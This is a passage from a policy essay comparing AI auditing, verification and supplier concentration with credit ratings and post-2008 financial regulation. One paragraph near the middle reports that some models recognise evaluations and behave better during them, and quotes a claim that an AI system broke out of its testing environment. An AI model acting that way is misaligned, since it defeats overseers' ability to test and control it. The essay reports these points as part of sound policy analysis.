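Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, defends the system on different grounds. Among the mortgage securities and CDOs that Moody's and S&P were rating in 2006, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over the next ten years. The agencies had ranked the risks correctly even in the worst-hit markets. But ranking the layers of one security is easy, because it only means listing them in payment order. In the copula example, changing r changes the layers' level of risk but not their order, and the level was what mattered to a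 highly leveraged bank.

### Licensing private verifiers for AI

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, and outsiders have few ways to check the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When a developer gives an assessor more access, it usually does so under a private contract, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the findings.

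Several American lawmakers want government-licensed private bodies to check AI. The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with stricter requirements for larger developers. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework.

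Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough and report at least every six months. The risks in question are incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The bill was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported later that month that OpenAI supported parts of it.

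State proposals rely more on incentives. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a pilot in Connecticut, where the consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Certification by one of them would help a company in court but not fully protect it. California's SB 813 would have gone further by shielding developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. The bill failed in this year's session.

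The same essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers under these schemes, much as issuers chose and paid rating agencies. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, call issuer-pays ratings the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

Supporters of private verification reply that a verifier would have more to lose than a rating agency did. The FRONTIER Act would require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this approach, wants verifiers to compete and to be held accountable for real-world outcomes. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation adds that licensed verifiers can change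 their methods as the technology changes, whereas technical standards written into law would go out of date.

Competition did not have this effect on ratings. Congress opened the rating business to more firms in 2006, and Lucas cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of 30,000 ratings in which the newer agencies tended to give higher grades than the established ones. Freedman's answer depends on the threat of losing the licence, which is weak if disasters are rare, because a lenient verifier could collect fees for years before being exposed. The FRONTIER Act would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Courts gave rating agencies similar protection by treating ratings as opinions and therefore as free speech.

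The bill does improve on the rating system in one respect. An investment bank that disliked a preliminary rating could hire another agency. Under the bill, a verifier would have to send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hide a bad one.

### Changing who pays

The bill forbids developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the result of the annual audit. That would not remove the conflict of interest, because the hope of being hired again was enough to lead rating agencies to give triple-A ratings, even without a bonus for doing so. The bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises how little the bill does to set up the office that would have to write those rules.

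The AI Frontiers essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer would lose its own money if it underestimated a developer's risks, so it would have a reason to assess them carefully. The Institute for Law & AI compares this with fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets nothing for also protecting the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street pays fewer claims when a fire does not spread.

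The 2008 crisis gives reason to doubt this remedy. AIG and the bond insurer Ambac had their own capital at risk and still insured CDOs on a vast scale. In November 2007, UBS estimated that Ambac would lose $4 billion on that business alone, when it had set aside $284 million for losses, and Ambac later failed to pay all its claims. AI insurers would also have less information. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that they often cannot see which models a customer runs or whether its safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had learned to price the risk but not to make customers reduce it.

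Nguyen and colleagues would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools but not for the standards that define "safe". Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, to use standard contracts that make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, and to wait before moving to or from a job at a developer. They also propose a body to audit the auditors. Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, accepts money from philanthropies, an AI insurance company, and current and former employees of AI developers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

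Verifiers could also be assigned at random, as reformers have long proposed for credit ratings. Mandel objected that an agency guaranteed its share of the work would have no reason to do it well. Lucas's evidence about lost skill suggests a similar and perhaps worse problem for AI. Credit analysts had a century of defaults to study, but Nguyen and colleagues find that AI evaluators have "no settled science of frontier assessment". Independent funding would remove one motive for inaccurate assessments, but evaluators would still need to work out how to make accurate ones.

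### How banks check their own models

Banks have had a different system for checking models since April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk management. The guidance is usually called SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. The regulators asked each bank to keep an inventory of its models, document how they worked, and validate them before use and regularly afterwards. Validation meant examining the theory and data behind a model, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with what happened.

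The central idea was "effective challenge", meaning that people who had not built a model should look for its flaws, with enough expertise to find them and enough standing in the bank to have them fixed. The same principles applied to models a bank bought from outside.

SR 11-7 became a popular template for AI because it applied to statistical models of almost any design and bank supervisors had years of experience using it. Lael Brainard, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, pointed to it in a 2018 speech on AI in finance. SR 11-7 also avoids the main weakness of issuer-pays ratings, since the bank checks the model, or hires someone to check it, and loses money if the model is wrong.

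On 17 April 2026 American bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, which they expect to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge and validation. But a footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, as "novel and rapidly evolving". Older kinds of machine learning remain covered. Banks have to decide for themselves on suitable controls for anything the guidance does not cover. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices.

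The footnote excludes the systems that many banks are most likely to have in common, and the practical reasons for excluding them are also reasons to check them more. A bank can compare a credit model's predicted defaults with the actual ones, but a language model that summarises loan applications produces no single number to compare. A bank that rents a foundation model may also never see its code or training data. The regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

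Even for the models it covers, SR 26-2 has the limit that Gensler saw in the older guidance. It suggests that a bank consider whether several of its own models depend on the same data or assumptions, but it does not address dependencies shared across banks.

### Where ratings and AI tests differ

Regulators had been writing credit ratings into their rules since 1933. Under the capital rules of the 2000s, an inflated rating misled a bank about risk and also allowed it to take on more leverage. AI evaluations mostly have no such legal effect. A mistaken evaluation may lead a hospital to use a dangerous model, but it does not let the hospital borrow more.

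Laws like California's SB 813 would make the checking of AI more like credit rating. If a certificate protects a developer in court, it is worth buying even if nobody believes it. In a 1995 speech to the SEC, which Lucas quotes, a Moody's executive described the same problem with ratings. Once regulators rely on them, issuers are paying for "a license from a government", and an agency can keep selling ratings after it has lost investors' trust.

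A rating also expressed a risk of default, and investors could later count the defaults. Most AI evaluations report how a model performed on a set of tests, without estimating how likely it is to cause harm in use. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would judge more broadly whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but they would not have to put a number on that risk. Without a number, people are less likely to treat an evaluation as a precise probability, the way investors treated a triple-A rating, but a verifier's mistakes are also harder to prove.

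Finally, when the agencies published their criteria, investment banks designed securities to exploit them, and an AI developer could similarly train a model for the test. But a model, unlike a mortgage, may also react to the test itself, since developers have found that some models can recognise an evaluation and behave better during it. When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it, Representative Erin Houchin said that a leading AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). An auditor with no financial tie to the developer would still have to deal with models that react to testing.

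## Dependence on a few suppliers and supervision of the whole system

A model that has passed every test can still stop working. If only one bank depends on it, the outage disrupts that bank, but if most banks do, the outage could affect as many firms at once as the failure of a very large bank.

### How a supplier becomes a single point of failure

The G20 governments created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) after the 2008 crisis to monitor risks that could spread across borders. In November 2024 it listed four ways AI could make finance less stable: dependence on a few outside suppliers, correlated markets, cyberattacks, and poor models, data or governance. It also found that financial firms were cautious with generative AI and apparently made little use of it in critical functions.

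The follow-up, the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), explains how to judge whether a supplier threatens the system. A service is critical to a firm if losing it could seriously impair the firm's viability, critical operations or ability to meet its main legal obligations. Supply is concentrated if firms rely on one or a few providers. Substitutability is how readily firms could switch to another provider. A service can meet one of these tests without posing a systemic risk. The danger comes from combinations, such as a fraud-screening model that most banks need to release payments and none can replace within a day.

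It is hard to judge whether a supplier can be replaced by looking at one customer at a time. Suppose supplier A serves half the market, and its rivals serve the other half and could take on 20 per cent more work. Any one of A's customers could switch easily. If A fails and all of them try to switch at once, the rivals can take only a fifth of them, because their spare capacity equals 10 per cent of the market. The portfolio insurers of 1987 made a similar mistake when each assumed that the market could absorb its sales.

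Using two suppliers helps less than it seems to if both depend on the same company. If each is down 0.1 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, both will be down together for about 32 seconds a year. If half of each one's downtime comes from a cloud provider they share, both will be down together for more than four hours a year.

The FSB divides the supply chain for generative AI into chips, cloud computing, training data, foundation models and applications. It found that chips are the most concentrated layer, that a few companies also dominate cloud computing, and that foundation models are tending toward concentration. Some companies now sell several layers together, which makes it harder to replace just one. Open-weight models counteract this because a bank can download them and run them on its own machines.

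The best figures on dependence come from surveys of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Outside suppliers implemented 17 per cent of the firms' AI uses in 2022 and 33 per cent in 2024. Over the same period, the three most commonly named model providers rose from 18 to 44 per cent of all providers named. The top three cloud companies had about three-quarters of cloud usage. But in 2024 firms rated only about 16 per cent of the uses implemented by outside suppliers as highly material.

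Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that a newer survey found third-party AI in 53 per cent of high-materiality systems. The 16 and 53 per cent figures have different bases, so dependence has not necessarily tripled. Still, the 2024 finding that firms kept generative AI away from critical work no longer offers much reassurance about third-party AI in general.

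Supervisors know less about how replaceable these services are. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many authorities asked firms about outside AI suppliers, but few asked which services were critical, and the FSB found little evidence that anyone was assessing in depth how easily services could be replaced. Most of the data came from firms' own judgements, and surveys generally left out the AI suppliers. The FSB also cites a paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that trading volume, price volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices all varied with ChatGPT outages. Some investors apparently already depend on ChatGPT, though none of those outages caused a crisis.

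### How banks and suppliers fail

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues compared AI with the known sources of financial crises in a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors the financial system as a whole. They describe too-big-to-fail banks as one example of a critical service with very few suppliers, and they expect AI to become another. Few new companies can afford to enter the market, and customers face high costs if they leave a supplier.

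Banks and AI suppliers fail differently, however. A bank fails when its losses exceed its capital or its lenders rush to withdraw their money, and each can cause the other. An AI supplier's customers have no deposits to withdraw, and if half of them lose confidence and leave, the service may even run faster for the rest.

A supplier is more likely to fail its customers through an outage. In October 2025 a large cloud outage affected many financial firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The FSB (2026) warned that rushed or badly executed patches against AI-enabled cyberattacks could add to such problems.

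Suppliers can also withdraw or replace a model. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that they may change the underlying model without adequate notice, and that customers may find it hard or impossible to return to the old version. A bank would notice an outage immediately but might take weeks to notice that a credit model had become slightly more lenient, and by then competitors using the same model would have become more lenient too.

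Most outages end within hours or days and leave customers' assets intact, whereas Lehman's creditors waited years for their money. An outage could still start a financial crisis if it came at the wrong time. Banks that cannot send payments leave other banks short of cash, and a lender may sell a fund's positions if the fund cannot meet a margin call.

An AI developer can also run out of money, particularly one that relies on the circular financing described earlier. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested a government backstop for the company's borrowing, then quickly withdrew the idea. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a bailout, arguing that other developers would take a failed company's place. His argument is more convincing for models than for the cloud companies that run them.

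### Which suppliers regulators oversee

European regulators can now oversee some of banks' suppliers directly instead of relying entirely on banks to check them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) gives them this power over critical third parties, meaning outside suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. In November 2025 they designated 19 such suppliers, starting from the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, as described in ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) lists the main types as cloud companies, data centres, network operators and providers of specialised financial technology. No company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, was designated.

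The UK named its first four critical third parties in July 2026, all subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In November it added five more, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Many investors share BlackRock's Aladdin platform and Bloomberg's data, so these two additions matter for the risk of herding as well as outages.

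Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models, so the British regime covers some AI developers through their cloud businesses. But oversight covers only the resilience of the services they provide to financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. A model that is always available would seem to count as resilient even if it gave forty banks the same bad forecast. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The first four designations covered the major cloud providers better than the major AI providers.

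### Two meanings of "systemic"

After 2008, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, devised a score for how much damage a bank's failure would do. It has five equally weighted categories: size, interconnectedness, substitutability, complexity and cross-border activity. The indicators in each category measure the bank's share of the total for a sample of large banks, in hundredths of a per cent, so a bank with 2 per cent of the total on every indicator scores 200. A bank that scores 130 or more counts as globally systemically important and must hold extra capital, from 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets at the bottom of the scale to 3.5 per cent at the top.

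The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk differently, as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but the developer can try to rebut this presumption.

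Training compute is a proxy for what a model can do and doesn't measure who depends on it. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk even if only ten companies use it, while a smaller model used in the payment systems of 3,000 banks is not. The European Commission can still designate the smaller model on other grounds, including its number of business users. Training compute is also becoming a worse proxy for capability. The FSB observes that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps, do more of their computing when they answer and need less investment in training.

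The AI Act borrowed more from finance than the word "systemic". It places heavier duties on a small group of companies, and its definition of systemic risk requires that the harm can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", which is close to the financial idea of contagion. It did not borrow the measurement of a company's place in a network or the extra capital requirements. Its duties, such as testing models, reducing risks and reporting serious incidents, fall on each developer separately, so bank supervisors would call them mostly microprudential.

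DORA is closer to the Basel approach, because its criteria include how many important financial firms rely on a supplier and how easily they could replace it. The EU can therefore treat the developer of a very capable model as a source of systemic risk under the AI Act while leaving it off the list of suppliers critical to finance. Both decisions could be right, because a model that could help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even if no bank uses it.

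### Stability tools after 2008

Since the crisis, supervisors have tested whether each large bank would have enough capital to survive the same hypothetical recession. The equivalent for AI would be to test which firms could keep operating if a major model failed or gave all its users bad advice at once. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and is governor of the Bank of England, has asked firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). But in October 2025 the FSB said that supervisors had no stress-test results or measures of how AI models interact, so it suggested indirect indicators, such as how many firms use each model.

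Circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far, date from the aftermath of the 1987 crash. In 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised them as a possible safeguard for AI. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that authorities may need to use them in more markets and more often, perhaps with AI deciding when. They suit trading because investors can usually wait fifteen minutes. Where a bank uses AI to approve payments, switching it off would cause the outage supervisors want to avoid.

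Large banks must also write resolution plans, which explain how the authorities could wind them down without a panic. The nearest equivalents for suppliers are the exit plans that DORA requires of financial firms and the British rule that a designated supplier must prepare for the end of a critical service. Both help customers leave a supplier, but no authority can take over a failed AI developer and have its models running under new management over a weekend, as American regulators can with a bank.

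Philipp Paech, a professor of financial law at the London School of Economics, recommends preparing such procedures in advance. His *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* contrasts the improvised handling of Bear Stearns and Lehman with the more orderly treatment of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. The treatment of Silicon Valley Bank was less orderly than Paech suggests, because the authorities made an exception to protect depositors above the insurance limit. Plans for an AI supplier would probably need exceptions too.

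Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that governments copy the FSB. Their "Geotechnology Stability Board" would bring national regulators together to prevent or respond to AI crises. The FSB's own work on AI suggests how such a board might work. Its decisions do not bind its members, and the 12 practices it finalised in October 2026 are voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). One is for firms to manage their dependence on outside AI suppliers, including concentration in the supply chain and plans for keeping the business going.

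Like model risk management, the practices address individual firms, but some of them respond to collective risks. The Cyber Risk Institute wrote during the consultation that practices for single institutions "may not fully address risks of this nature on their own". The FSB (2026) said it had not designed the practices for the new risks from frontier models, the most capable ones. Less than three months later, Bailey called the cyber risk from those models the most immediate concern for the financial system.

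Capital buffers have no real counterpart for AI suppliers. A bank's capital works because its losses are in money, so another billion dollars of capital covers another billion of losses. Money does not restore a model that has gone offline. Spare computing capacity or a tested replacement would, but no regulator requires AI suppliers to hold a fixed amount of either. Cecchetti and colleagues propose two partial substitutes. Banks could hold more capital against operational failures that involve AI, and AI providers could be required to keep some "skin in the game", so that they lose money when their products cause harm. They add that this would first require clear rules on who is legally responsible.

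AI has no lender of last resort either. A central bank can lend to a sound bank in a run because it can create money, but nobody can create computing power as quickly. Even for banks, *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that an FSB review found gaps in the public funds meant to support failing banks temporarily. If AI speeds up runs, central banks may also have to lend faster and to more kinds of firms. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that central banks could use AI to do so.

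Cecchetti and colleagues think that adjusting existing financial rules will probably be enough, but they concede that concentration among AI providers and the uniformity of models may require fundamental changes. Those two problems are much of what people mean when they compare AI with 2008. The existing rules were designed for companies with balance sheets that supervisors can inspect.

### Light-touch regulation and its critics

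Before the crisis, American regulators often trusted financial firms to restrain themselves. From 2004 the SEC supervised the big investment banks through a voluntary programme. Its chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme in September 2008, after most of the banks had failed, been sold or changed their legal form, and said that voluntary regulation does not work. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission counted $2.7 billion in federal lobbying spending reported by the financial industry between 1999 and 2008.

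Capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee, can also happen without lobbying. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that supervisors who use commercial AI tools may rely too heavily on the industry's reports and assurances, as they did with complex derivatives before 2008. They would prefer supervisors to build their own AI systems, but that would be expensive, and supervisors would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

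Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). She also chairs the FSB committee that produced the sound practices. Her approach makes sense for one bank at a time, since checking an email assistant as thoroughly as a credit model would waste effort. But a use that is low-risk at one bank can create a larger risk when many banks rely on the same tool. If every trading desk reads the news through the same summarising tool, one misleading summary may reach all of them within hours.

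Paech sees the years before 2008 as a close precedent for AI policy. His article is based on a 2026 OECD working paper by Paech and Cohen, *Regulatory Governance of the Digital Economy*, on what regulators of technology companies can learn from financial regulation. Paech argues that supervisors need powers to act before harm occurs, and that reporting duties must be in place before a crisis because supervisors cannot act on risks they don't know about. He also wants similar activities to face similar rules whatever their legal form, because risk built up in the shadow banks before 2008.

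Paech worries about the EU's recent changes to the AI Act. Lawmakers have postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, to December 2027 and August 2028. Systems already in use by those dates can largely avoid the rules, so a longer delay lets more systems avoid them. The postponement does not affect the duties for models that pose systemic risk, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026.

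Acting early has risks too. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, critics replied that licensing would protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. Rules can also make firms more alike, as Gensler and Bailey feared. Finance had plenty of detailed rules before 2008, and banks became more fragile while complying with them. The Basel II capital standards let large banks calculate some of their own requirements with their own models, and other capital rules rewarded banks for holding the same triple-A securities.

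These objections are strongest against rules that specify an approved kind of model or limit who may build one. They are weaker against Paech's reporting duties, which would leave firms free to choose different suppliers and would show supervisors when firms rely on the same ones. Such duties would still be a burden, and a small bank may not know which cloud company its AI vendor uses.

Paech thinks regulating AI will be harder than regulating finance was after 2008. Financial supervisors could agree on the goal of stability even when they disagreed about how to achieve it. Governments regulating AI have conflicting aims for privacy, competition, free expression and innovation, and technical standards cannot settle those conflicts. Paech proposes that they make binding agreements where their interests coincide and accept differences elsewhere. Keeping banks running during an outage is one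 of the easier places to start, and British and EU regulators have already signed an agreement to coordinate their oversight of critical suppliers.
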